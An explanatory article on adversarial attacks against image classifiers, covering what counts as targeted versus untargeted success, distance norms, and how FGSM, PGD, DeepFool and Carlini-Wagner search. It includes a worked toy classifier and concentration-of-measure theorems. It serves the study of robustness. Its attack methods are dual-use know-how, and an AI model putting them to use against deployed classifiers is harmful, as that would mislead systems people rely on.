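# When adversarial attacks on image classifiers succeed: guarantees, unintended classes and measurement

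## What it means for an attack on an image classifier to succeed

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to a picture so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. The changed picture is called an adversarial example, and to a person it usually looks the same as the original. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to work from 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013, groups led by Szegedy and Biggio independently found an effective way to compute such examples, and Szegedy's group showed that it works on neural networks that classify images.

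An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it assigns the particular wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Descriptions of the field often conflate the two. NIST's glossary defines an adversarial example by misclassification alone, but NIST's chapter on these attacks introduces adversarial examples as samples whose label can change "to an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice". Carlini and Wagner (2016) state in the abstract of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that for any picture and any target label "it is possible" to find a similar picture with that label, but a few pages later they write that this is "often possible". Which wording is right depends on how success is defined.

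### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. A grey picture has one number per pixel, between 0 and 1, and a colour picture has three. A neural network puts this list through many layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear steps, and ends with one raw score for each class, the logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities:

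pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Suppose there are three classes and a photograph of a cat gets the logits 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for fox. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, and the label is "cat". Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the label is always the class with the highest logit.

A decision region is the set of all inputs that get the same label. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) defines the region of class j as all inputs for which the score of j exceeds every other score. Two regions meet where their scores tie. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes the regions of one common type of network as unions of flat-sided shapes, and cites a 1989 result that two layers are enough to produce a region in several separate pieces. Trained image classifiers may have simpler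 regions. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) tests whether a loop of pictures with one label bounds a surface of pictures with the same label, and reports evidence that it does. Whatever the shape of the regions, an attack succeeds by moving a picture across a boundary, and a targeted attack must move it into the region of the target class.

### How large a change is

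Three norms are in common use for measuring the change. L0 counts the pixels that differ. (In colour pictures Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three numbers differs.) L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square each difference, add the squares, take the root. L-infinity is the largest single difference. Take a picture of four grey pixels, all at 0.5, and change it in two ways:

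| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.3 to one pixel | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Add 0.1 to all four | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first change is smaller under L0 but larger under the other two norms, so "a small change" means little unless the norm is specified.

The L2 size of a change also depends on the number of pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Raising every one by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives an L-infinity change of 0.004 and an L2 change of about 1.5. Nobody would see the difference, yet its L2 size is larger than the 1.0 for turning one grey pixel from black to white. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a classifier for the thousand classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, give wrong labels by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. To compare changes across resolutions,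 Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, divide the squared L2 change by the number of values in the picture.

None of these norms measures how different two images look to people. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) compares two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple and the other adds random noise, but both have the same L2 size, 19.

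Researchers use a norm either to limit the size of a change or to find the smallest change that produces the required label for a given picture and classifier. The limit is called the perturbation budget, usually written ε, and the size of the smallest change is called the minimum distortion. An adversarial example exists within the budget when the minimum distortion is no larger than ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, expresses the same idea as a radius around each picture and calls a picture ε-robust if its radius exceeds ε.

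### Two goals and three outcomes

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to a picture x, c(x) for the true label, and x' for the changed picture. Both kinds of attack must keep ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε. The goals are then:

- untargeted: f(x') ≠ c(x)
- targeted: f(x') = t, for a target class t that differs from c(x)

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, write targeted and untargeted attacks as one problem, in which the classifier must assign the adversarial image x' a label from a set T. For a targeted attack, T contains only the target class, and for an untargeted attack it contains every label except the true one. Any successful targeted attack is therefore also a successful untargeted one, but the reverse holds only when there are two classes. On ImageNet, 999 labels satisfy the untargeted goal and one satisfies the targeted goal.

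The minimum distortion for an untargeted attack is the smallest of the minimum distortions for all possible targets, so a targeted attack can never need less. Carlini and Wagner therefore treat an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate way of attacking every target and keeping the closest result. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends heavily on how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target (the average case), for the hardest target for each image, and for the easiest, which is in effect an untargeted result. On ImageNet, they approximated the easiest and hardest cases by sampling 100 targets.

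In the cat example, an attack with "fox" as its target might move the logits from 3, 2 and 0 to 1.5 for cat, 2.4 for dog and 2.1 for fox, so that the classifier outputs "dog". Zhang and colleagues' test for an untargeted attack subtracts the true class's logit from the highest wrong one, and counts a result of zero or more as a success. Here the result is 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9, so the attack succeeds by that test. The matching test for a targeted attack uses the margin loss, which is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, and requires it to be below zero. Here it is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, so the targeted attack fails, even though the fox logit has risen by 2.1 and overtaken the cat logit.

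In a targeted attack, the classifier can assign the changed picture to the target class, the correct class, or some other class. The last outcome is an unintended misclassification, which counts as a failure under the targeted test but a success under the untargeted one.

Classifiers also mislabel pictures that no one has attacked. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right on only 80% of pictures, an attack that aims for the easiest wrong class needs no change on the other 20%. When an attacked picture gets a label that is neither its true class nor the attacker's target, an experimenter can attribute that label to the attack only if the classifier labeled the original picture correctly.

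### Wrong compared with what

The untargeted goal above compares the new label with the true label of the original picture. That is one choice of three. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions then in the literature by what f(x') has to differ from:

- prediction change: f(x') ≠ f(x), the label that the classifier gave before
- corrupted instance: f(x') ≠ c(x), the true label of the original picture
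- error region: f(x') ≠ c(x'), the true label of the changed picture

The definitions can give different results for the same picture. Tramèr and colleagues took a 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and changed 20 pixels so that people see a 5. Some classifiers still output 3. That matches both their earlier output and the original label, so the changed picture is not an adversarial example under the prediction-change or corrupted-instance definitions. It is one under the error-region definition, because the picture is now a 5 and the classifier is wrong. A perfect classifier would correctly output 3 for the original and 5 for the changed picture, but the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions would still count the changed picture as an adversarial example.

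Diochnos and colleagues also state when the definitions agree. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree if the classifier labels the original image correctly, f(x) = c(x). The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree if the change leaves the true label the same, c(x') = c(x), a condition they call truth proximity. Both conditions mostly hold for accurate classifiers and small changes, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat the three definitions as nearly equivalent.

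It is not safe in general to assume that a change within the budget leaves the correct label the same, though this seems reasonable for photographs and tiny budgets. Tramèr and colleagues examined an MNIST classifier with a proof that, for 87% of the test pictures, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could make it output a wrong label. They then made pictures by hand within that limit, and the classifier agreed with human labellers on 12% of them. The proof was sound, but a change of 0.4 per pixel is large enough to turn one digit into another.

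The definitions can also disagree about how large a change is needed. Diochnos and colleagues worked this out for a toy problem in which the inputs are random strings of bits and the true answer is "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. The learned classifier has its own list, with h bits on it. Changing the classifier's output (prediction change) takes about h/2 bit flips on average. Causing a real mistake (error region) takes on average at most one flip more than the length of the shorter list, provided that the two lists differ. With 100 bits on the classifier's list and 10 on the true one, the average is about 50 flips under prediction change and at most 11 under error region.

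The error-region definition seems right in principle. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) adopts it because, under the alternative, a classifier that always gives the true label can still have a positive risk. But true labels for the changed images are usually unavailable, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out. That paper therefore uses the corrupted-instance definition, which needs only the original image's label.

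A targeted attack can also meet its goal without causing the classifier to make a mistake. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) includes a version of prediction change for a chosen label, and notes that under prediction change in general, the new label may or may not be the true label of the changed picture. For example, if an attack with target 5 changes a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5, the output "5" meets the attack's goal and is correct.

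### Four claims behind the word "guarantee"

Someone who writes that a targeted attack is guaranteed to work may be making any of four claims.

The weakest claim is that an adversarial example exists: for a given image, target class t and budget ε, some x' within ε of the image satisfies f(x') = t. This claim concerns only the classifier, not an algorithm for finding x'. Diochnos and colleagues stress that finding a suitable x' can be computationally infeasible even when one exists. An existence proof for untargeted attacks also doesn't automatically extend to targeted ones because, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues observe, the target class may occupy only a small part of the input space.

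A claim about finding adversarial examples concerns a particular algorithm. If the algorithm succeeds on a picture, an example exists for that picture, but if it fails, one may still exist. Defensive distillation shows how misleading such failures can be. It trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one outputs, and it had cut the success rate of the attacks of its day from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that found adversarial examples for 100% of the pictures they tried on distilled networks, which showed that the earlier attacks had missed examples that existed. Their 100% success rate on a set of test pictures is strong evidence about those networks, but it doesn't prove that the algorithm must succeed on the next picture.

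An adversarial example at distance d shows only that the minimum distortion is at most d. Showing that no closer example exists requires a proof, which Carlini and Wagner describe as substantially harder in practice than running an attack. Many attacks do not try to find the minimum. The fast gradient sign method, for example, changes every pixel in a single step and was designed for speed.

The last claim is that the example will work on another system. The attacker computes x' on one classifier, the surrogate, and submits it to another, which *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of such transfer attacks, calls the victim model. (Many papers call the victim the "target model", a term unrelated to the target class.) No result about the surrogate f, not even an exact minimum distortion, determines what the victim g outputs for the same picture.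 *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines separate transfer rates for untargeted and targeted attacks. Both are conditional probabilities, because a joint probability would also depend on the accuracy of the two classifiers and on how often the attack succeeds on the surrogate. The two rates can differ for the same batch of pictures. For example, if the surrogate outputs "fox" for the altered cat and the victim outputs "dog", the picture counts as a successful transfer under the untargeted rate but not the targeted one.

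## How the standard attacks search, and why none guarantees the chosen class

A white-box attack can read a classifier's weights and compute its logits and gradients for any input. The standard attacks can still miss a target class that lies within the perturbation budget, for two separate reasons. Some attacks optimise a quantity that differs slightly from the goal, and no standard attack can confirm that it has found the optimum on a real network. The first problem occurs even in a classifier small enough to solve by hand.

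### A classifier with two inputs

Take a classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three classes, whose logits are

- A = 2
- B = x₁ + 4x₂
- C = 2x₁ + x₂

At the starting point (0, 0), the logits are 2, 0 and 0, so the label is A. The target class is C. The attack may change each input by at most ε, which is an L-infinity budget. The inputs are otherwise unbounded, unlike real pixels, which must stay between 0 and 1.

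Raising both inputs by the full ε gives B its largest value, 5ε, which exceeds 2 once ε is above 0.4. C can reach at most 3ε, which exceeds 2 only when ε is above 2/3. The smallest change that leaves A therefore has size 0.4 and leads into B.

An input is classified as C when C's logit exceeds those of both A and B. It exceeds A's when 2x₁ + x₂ > 2 and B's when x₁ > 3x₂. Raising x₁ helps satisfy both conditions, so we can set x₁ = ε. Then x₂ must lie above 2 − 2ε and below ε/3, which is possible only if ε is larger than 6/7, about 0.857. At ε = 6/7, the two limits meet at the point (6/7, 2/7), where all three logits equal 2.

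At a budget of 0.6, the targeted attack is impossible because C cannot exceed 1.8. An untargeted attack succeeds easily at the same budget, since (0.6, 0.6) gives B = 3. At 0.8, C can overtake A, for example at (0.8, 0.5), where C = 2.1, but B is 2.8 at that point. At 0.9, the targeted attack becomes possible, with x₁ at or near 0.9 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.3. The part of C inside the budget is a thin triangle that fills about 0.07% of the square of allowed changes, while B fills about 22%. Unless stated otherwise, the budget from here on is 0.9, so a targeted adversarial example exists, but an attack may not find it.

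### From a label to a loss

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) defines the targeted problem as finding the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = t and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. A search algorithm can't use the label condition alone to choose a direction, because the label is constant throughout a decision region and changes only at the boundary. A small step from (0, 0) in any direction leaves the label at A, so the label alone does not show which way C lies.

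Attacks therefore replace the condition with a loss, a number that changes gradually as the logits change. The gradient of the loss gives, for each input, the rate at which the loss changes as that input rises. Carlini and Wagner compared seven such losses and required each to be zero or less exactly when the label is t.

The margin loss meets this requirement, apart from ties. In the example, it is the larger of the scores for A and B, minus the score for C, so it is negative exactly when the label is C.

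Cross-entropy loss does not meet it. For the target C it is

−log p(C) = log(1 + e^(A−C) + e^(B−C))

and it falls as the probability of C rises. But the label depends on which probability is largest, and the size of p(C) alone often doesn't settle that. If the loss is below log 2, about 0.69, then p(C) is above one half and no other class can be ahead. If the loss is above log m, where m is the number of classes, then p(C) is below 1/m and some other class must be ahead. Between the two values the loss leaves the label open. With three classes that range runs from 0.69 to 1.10, and with the thousand classes of ImageNet it runs from 0.69 to 6.91.

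The example has a failure and a success inside that range, and the failure has the lower cross-entropy loss:

| Point | A | B | C | Label | Cross-entropy loss for C | Margin loss for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | 2 | 0 | 0 | A | 2.24 | 2 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | B | 2.02 | 1.8 |
| (0.9, 0) | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | A | 0.97 | 0.2 |
| (0.9, 0.275) | 2 | 2 | 2.075 | C | 1.05 | −0.075 |

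Within the budget, cross-entropy is lowest at (0.9, 0), to three decimal places. Both exponentials in the formula shrink as x₁ rises, so x₁ goes to 0.9. Raising x₂ shrinks e^(A−C), but it raises B four times as fast as C, so e^(B−C) grows. The two effects balance at x₂ ≈ 0.0003. C then has a probability of 0.38 and A has 0.46, so the label is still A. B's probability is much lower, but it still increases the cross-entropy for the target.

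B's score affects the margin loss only when B is the strongest rival to C. With x₁ at 0.9, the gap A − C equals 0.2 − x₂ and the gap B − C equals 3x₂ − 0.9. The larger gap is smallest where the two are equal, at x₂ = 0.275, and there C leads both A and B by 0.075. C's probability is only 0.35, lower than at the failed point, but A and B have 0.325 each.

A better optimiser would not help here, because (0.9, 0) already optimises cross-entropy exactly, and cross-entropy is the wrong quantity to optimise. The cross-entropy optimum enters C only when the budget reaches about 1.01. For every budget between 0.857 and 1.01, a targeted adversarial example exists, but even a perfectly optimised cross-entropy attack misses it.

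The result also depends on the scale of the logits, even though the scale doesn't affect any label. Multiplying all three logits by 10 leaves the margin optimum where it was but moves the cross-entropy optimum to about (0.9, 0.248), which is in C. At larger scales the largest exponential dominates the others, and cross-entropy behaves more and more like the margin loss.

A loss can also be too strict. One of the seven objectives that Carlini and Wagner tried reaches zero only when the target's probability reaches one half, so it would still be above zero at the successful point in the table, where that probability is 0.35.

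### L-BFGS: trading distance against loss

Szegedy and colleagues could not solve their exact problem for a network, so they solved an easier one many times over:

minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t), with every pixel between 0 and 1

The constant c sets how heavily the attack penalises distance from the original image. For each value of c, the attack runs L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses successive gradients to estimate how the loss curves, and then checks the label. It stops when the search over c has narrowed down to the closest example it can find with the label t. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes this as a search for the minimum c that works. Because c multiplies the distance, however, the closest example comes from the largest c that still gives the label t, and Carlini and Wagner restate the method as a search for the closest example. The target can be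 any class, and in one well-known set of pictures the network AlexNet labels every altered image "ostrich".

Szegedy and colleagues write that this method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), but gives an approximation for neural networks. With cross-entropy, the method can miss the exact answer even when the loss is convex, as it is for linear logits such as those in the example. As c falls, the optimum moves away from (0, 0) and first enters C near (1.009, −0.017), at an L2 distance of about 1.01. The nearest point of C is (6/7, 2/7), at a distance of 0.90, so the attack reaches the target class but overestimates the minimum distortion by about 12%. Its largest change to one input is above 0.9, so an experimenter who tested the result against the L-infinity budget would record a failure.

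### The fast gradient sign method: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the assumption that networks behave almost linearly near a picture. If the slopes of the loss stayed constant, the best change under an L-infinity budget would be to move every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. The untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label y, and the targeted form lowers the loss for t:

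- untargeted: x' = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y))
- targeted: x' = x − ε·sign(∇L(x, t))

The attack stops after this one step, whatever the label turns out to be.

In the example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for C at (0, 0) is about (−1.68, −0.47). Both slopes are negative, so the targeted step raises both inputs and arrives at (0.9, 0.9). The logits there are 2 for A, 4.5 for B and 2.7 for C, so the label is B, an unintended misclassification. The gradient was correct at the starting point, where A holds 79% of the probability and raising x₂ helps C catch up with A. Over a step of 0.9, though, B overtakes both. A different budget would not help, because the step always ends at (ε, ε), where the logit for B is 5ε and the logit for C is only 3ε.

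With only two classes, an attack that changes the classifier's answer cannot land in an unintended class. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the fast gradient sign method is exact and finds the most damaging change the budget allows. They note that with more classes, it is usually impossible to find one change that lines up with the weights of every class. They also warn about a related procedure, which takes a gradient step from random noise to make an image that the classifier assigns to class i. They write that having more classes raises the risk of "inadvertently increasing the activation of a different class j".

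Even the untargeted version is not guaranteed to work on networks. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) report that on some datasets the single step left some labels unchanged even with a very large ε. A longer step in the same direction does not help once the slopes have changed.

### Projected gradient descent: many small steps

The obvious repair is to take a short step, recompute the gradient and repeat. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this and keeps the result within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test, in this untargeted form:

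xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α·sign(∇L(xᵏ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which for an L-infinity budget clips any input value that has moved by more than ε back to that limit. A targeted attack replaces y with t and the plus sign with a minus. The attack stops after a set number of steps or when the loss stops improving, and neither condition depends on whether the predicted label is t.

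Suppose the targeted version runs on the example with cross-entropy loss and a step of 0.1. The slope for x₁ always points the same way, so x₁ rises until it reaches 0.9. The slope for x₂ changes sign when B reaches 2 − log 3 (about 0.90), so the attack raises x₂ while B is below that value and lowers x₂ while B is above it. The path starts (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2), (0.3, 0.1), (0.4, 0.2) and ends by alternating between (0.9, 0) and (0.9, 0.1). The label is A at every step. PGD corrects the single step's overshoot into B, but it settles around the cross-entropy optimum, which is on A's side of its boundary with the target class.

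Changing only the loss, to the margin loss, changes the outcome. With a step of 0.04, the attack ends up alternating between (0.9, 0.24) and (0.9, 0.28), both in C.

The evidence for PGD on real networks is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at many local maxima of the loss that were far apart, but the final loss values were similar, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find significantly better maxima, but said their experiments did not rule out isolated maxima with a much larger loss.

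That evidence applies to untargeted attacks, since the measured loss was for the true label. We can infer little from it about whether an attack will reach a chosen class. Two runs can end in different wrong classes with the same loss for the true label, and a set of similar maxima might include none in the target's region.

### DeepFool: the nearest boundary

DeepFool has no target anywhere in its objective. It looks for the smallest change, usually measured in L2, that gives the picture any new label. At each step it does the following:

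1. For every other class k, compute the difference between the logit of k and that of the original class, and the gradient of that difference.
2. Treat each difference as linear, and estimate the distance to each boundary as the size of the difference divided by the norm of its gradient.
3. Move to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise repeat from the new point.

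For an L-infinity budget, step 2 divides by the sum of the absolute slopes, and step 3 moves every pixel by the same amount. In the example, the estimated distances are 2/(1 + 4) = 0.4 to B and 2/(2 + 1) ≈ 0.67 to C. DeepFool therefore moves to (0.4, 0.4), where A and B tie. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final change by 1.02 to cross the boundary, which gives (0.408, 0.408) and the label B.

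DeepFool looks for the smallest change that gives an image any wrong class, which makes it an untargeted attack. For linear logits its distance estimates are exact, so it finds that minimum, plus the 2% overshoot. A network's boundaries are curved, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their algorithm is greedy and not guaranteed to converge to the smallest change. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack code, lists DeepFool as an attack that cannot target a chosen class.

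Later researchers built targeted versions. *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 version by Gajjar and colleagues, which moves the image towards the boundary between the original class and the target until the label is t or the change reaches a limit. It can get stuck before reaching t, so a second form starts again from the altered image. Labib and colleagues' own version runs until the label is t and the target's probability passes a chosen threshold, with a cap of 100 steps in their experiments. To save computation, it calculates gradients only for the target and original classes.

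That saving can make the attack fail, as the example shows. The gradient of C − A is (2, 1), so the first L2 step goes to (0.8, 0.4), where A and C are both 2. But B is 2.4, so the label is B and the loop continues. Every further step goes in the same direction, because the calculation never includes B. At any point (2s, s) along that line, B is 6s and C is 5s, so the attack never produces the label C, however long it runs. The stopping rule is correct for a targeted attack, but it guarantees only that the attack will not stop early and report a false success.

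An attack called "targeted" doesn't always have to produce the target class. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces FAB, which builds on DeepFool by adding a pull back towards the original picture and continuing after the first success to find closer examples. For datasets with many classes, the paper offers a "targeted" form that moves towards the boundary with one fixed class, because this takes less computation than checking all of them. Any wrong label still counts as a success, so in this report's terms it is an untargeted attack with a preferred direction.

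### The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack: distance plus margin

Carlini and Wagner kept the structure of the L-BFGS attack, a distance plus a weighted loss, and changed the loss, the handling of pixel limits and the optimiser. Their attack minimises

‖x' − x‖² + c·max(margin loss(x'), −κ)

where the norm is L2 and c now multiplies the loss, so a larger c puts more weight on reaching the target. The number κ sets how far ahead the target must be. At κ = 0, the setting they used for their main attacks, the second term stops improving as soon as the target draws level with its strongest rival. A larger κ rewards the optimiser for pushing further into the target's region.

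Pixels must stay between 0 and 1, but clipping values to that range can hinder the search. If the clipping is part of the loss, the gradient is zero for a pixel far outside the range, so gradient descent has no signal for moving it back. Clipping as a separate step interferes with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every value of w gives a valid pixel.

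Their routine then has three nested parts:

- For a given c, the optimiser Adam follows the gradient, for up to 10,000 steps in their comparison of objectives.
- An outer binary search, 20 rounds in the same comparison, looks for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds.
- To reduce the risk of a bad local minimum, they repeat the descent from several random points near the original picture, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

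The attack's last step rounds each pixel to one of the 256 values an image file can store. Rounding can undo a very small change, so where necessary the attack adjusts pixels one at a time until it works again. This repair never failed in the reported experiments.

In the example, with no pixel limits, the attack finds the exact nearest point of C, (6/7, 2/7), for any c above about 0.90. For smaller c, the optimum lies outside C. The nearest point is at a distance of 0.90, compared with 1.01 for the cross-entropy version. All three logits tie there, and any positive κ moves the optimum inside C. The margin loss works well here because it is zero along the whole boundary of the target's region, so once c is large enough, the distance term alone determines which boundary point the attack returns.

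On networks, the same change of loss mainly reduced how far the attack had to change the image. On 1,000 MNIST instances with random targets, attacks with either loss reached the target every time, but the average L2 change was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin loss. An attack with no distance limit can make up for a poor loss by changing the image more, but under a fixed budget it fails when the change it needs exceeds the budget.

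Carlini and Wagner write that gradient descent, which their attack uses to search, is greedy, can get stuck in a local minimum and is not guaranteed to find the optimal solution. They also choose c by a rule of thumb, taking the smallest value that works. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance given by the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. These figures don't measure the gap to the true minimum distortion, because "best" here means the best result their own attack produced.

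### What real networks add

In the example, a correct loss and a sensible search are enough because the logits are linear and the margin loss is convex. For a neural network, finding the minimum distortion is NP-hard, as Croce and Hein note, so no known algorithm solves every case in practical time as networks grow. They therefore describe attacks as heuristics. Even with the margin loss, a final value above zero shows only that this search failed.

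One reason is that the loss has many local minima. A descent that reaches one stops there, even if a lower one lies elsewhere within the budget. In theory, PGD can stop at other kinds of points too. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) analyses a continuous version of the untargeted attack, with infinitely small steps. This version stops where the gradient is zero, or where the picture is at the edge of the budget and the gradient points straight outwards. The gradient is zero at local maxima of the loss, but also at saddle points, where the loss could still rise in some other direction. The paper adds a correction that pushes the path away from saddle points, but the formula sums over all of them, so using it requires knowing where they are.

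Attacks can also fail because the loss is flat. In an untargeted attack with cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more certain of the correct class. If the example's logits are multiplied by 100, the probabilities of B and C at the start fall to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use store this as zero, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves, although B is as close as before. The targeted loss still has a usable slope at that point because the target's probability is low. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published defence for CIFAR-10. PGD left 90.2% of the pictures correctly labelled on the original network, but only 12.9% after they divided the logits by a million, which changes no label. DeepFool and FAB avoid this problem because they divide a difference of logits by its gradient, which cancels the scale.

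Carlini and Wagner found a similar flatness in objectives built on the target's probability. They found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. c therefore has to be very large to get the attack moving (about a million on average for one objective). Once the curve steepens, the same c outweighs the distance term, so the descent moves quickly towards the target without keeping the change to the image small.

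Step size also matters, and a good value for one network may be a bad one for another. On the rescaled CIFAR-10 network, raising the PGD step from a tenth of the budget to half of it cut the share of correctly labelled pictures from 12.9% to 2.5%. The effect can be arbitrary. In the example, PGD with the margin loss and a step of 0.1 ends by alternating between x₂ = 0.2, where C ties with A, and x₂ = 0.3, where C ties with B. It steps over the target's region each time, whereas the step of 0.04 landed inside it. With cross-entropy, by contrast, a step of 0.28 takes the attack into C, at (0.9, 0.28), on its fifth move and out again on its sixth. Checking the label after every step would record this success, but checking only the final picture might miss it.

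Restarts from random points help when an attack gets stuck in a bad local minimum, but they help less when the loss itself is the problem. In the example, cross-entropy has a single minimum, so with small enough steps every restart ends near (0.9, 0), where the label is A. Some runs may pass through C on the way, which is another reason to check the label at every step. On a network, more restarts can only add successes, but no number of failed restarts proves that the target class is unreachable.

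## What theorems prove about targeted adversarial examples

A geometric argument can sometimes prove that a picture with the target label exists near the original, without searching for one. If a decision region takes up enough of the space of possible pictures, most points in that space are close to it, whatever its shape. Researchers first applied this fact to untargeted attacks, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later extended it to targeted ones. Both results rely on assumptions that photographs don't seem to satisfy.

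### Why most points are close to any large region

A picture made of n numbers between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. For a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, n is 12,288. Two random points in that cube are usually about 45 apart in L2 distance.

We can divide the cube into a dark half, where the numbers average less than 0.5, and a bright half. The shortest way from a bright picture to the dark half is to lower every number by the same amount, which is usually tiny because the average of 12,288 random numbers is almost always very close to 0.5. The L2 distance from a random picture to the boundary has a standard deviation of 0.29, however many pixels there are. About 99.97% of the cube therefore lies in the dark half or within a distance of 1 of it. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture, alters each number by 0.009.

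Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. It holds for any region that fills at least half of the cube, and the proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a statement about which shapes grow least when we add a border of fixed width. In the oldest version, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains, the shapes lie in a flat plane and the answer is a disc. For the cube, a region with at least half the volume, together with all points within an L2 distance ε of it, leaves out at most this share of the volume:

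e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

At ε = 1 that is 0.7%. The dark half does better than this, but the formula has to cover every possible shape.

### The untargeted theorem

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this inequality into a theorem about classifiers. They assume that the pictures of class c follow a probability density over the cube that never exceeds some number U, and that the classifier gives the label c to at most half of the cube. Then for a random picture of class c, with probability at least

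1 − U·e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

either the classifier already mislabels the picture, or some picture within an L2 distance ε gets a different label. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this is a typo and that the proof gives π.)

The points that the classifier does not label c fill at least half of the cube, so nearly all of the cube lies within ε of one of them. Images that are safe from attack must lie in the small remaining volume, and an image from class c falls there with probability at most U times that volume. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it applies to every classifier.

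The strength of this guarantee depends on U. If the pictures of a class are spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and at most 0.7% of them are safe at ε = 1. But if the class uses only half of the range of each number, its volume is 2⁻ⁿ, so U is at least 2ⁿ. For pictures with 12,288 numbers, the theorem then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 52, which is more than the usual distance between two random pictures.

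The same formula holds for an L-infinity budget, but it guarantees little below a budget of 1, and a budget of 1 already allows any change. Shafahi and colleagues show that the formula can't be made much stronger, because some regions grow almost as slowly as it allows. They prove a separate bound for changing only a few of a picture's numbers. For an evenly spread class, it implies that at least 99% of the pictures either already have a wrong label or can be given one by changing at most 256 of the 12,288 numbers.

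### From any wrong class to a chosen one

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cover target classes that fill much less than half of the cube. They assume that every decision region has a volume of at least V₀, which must not shrink as the number of pixels grows. Their proof extends the target region in two stages.

1. Add all points within a distance ε₀ of the region, where ε₀ is large enough for the result to fill at least half of the cube.
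2. Add all points within a further distance ε. By the inequality for large regions, this covers nearly everything.

The only new step is finding ε₀, and any value above √(ln(1/V₀)/π) works. Suppose the extended region still fills less than half of the cube after the first stage. Then the rest fills more than half, so all but a share e^(−πε₀²) of the cube lies within ε₀ of the rest. The original target region lies more than ε₀ from the rest, so its volume is at most e^(−πε₀²). But this is less than V₀ for any such ε₀, which is a contradiction.

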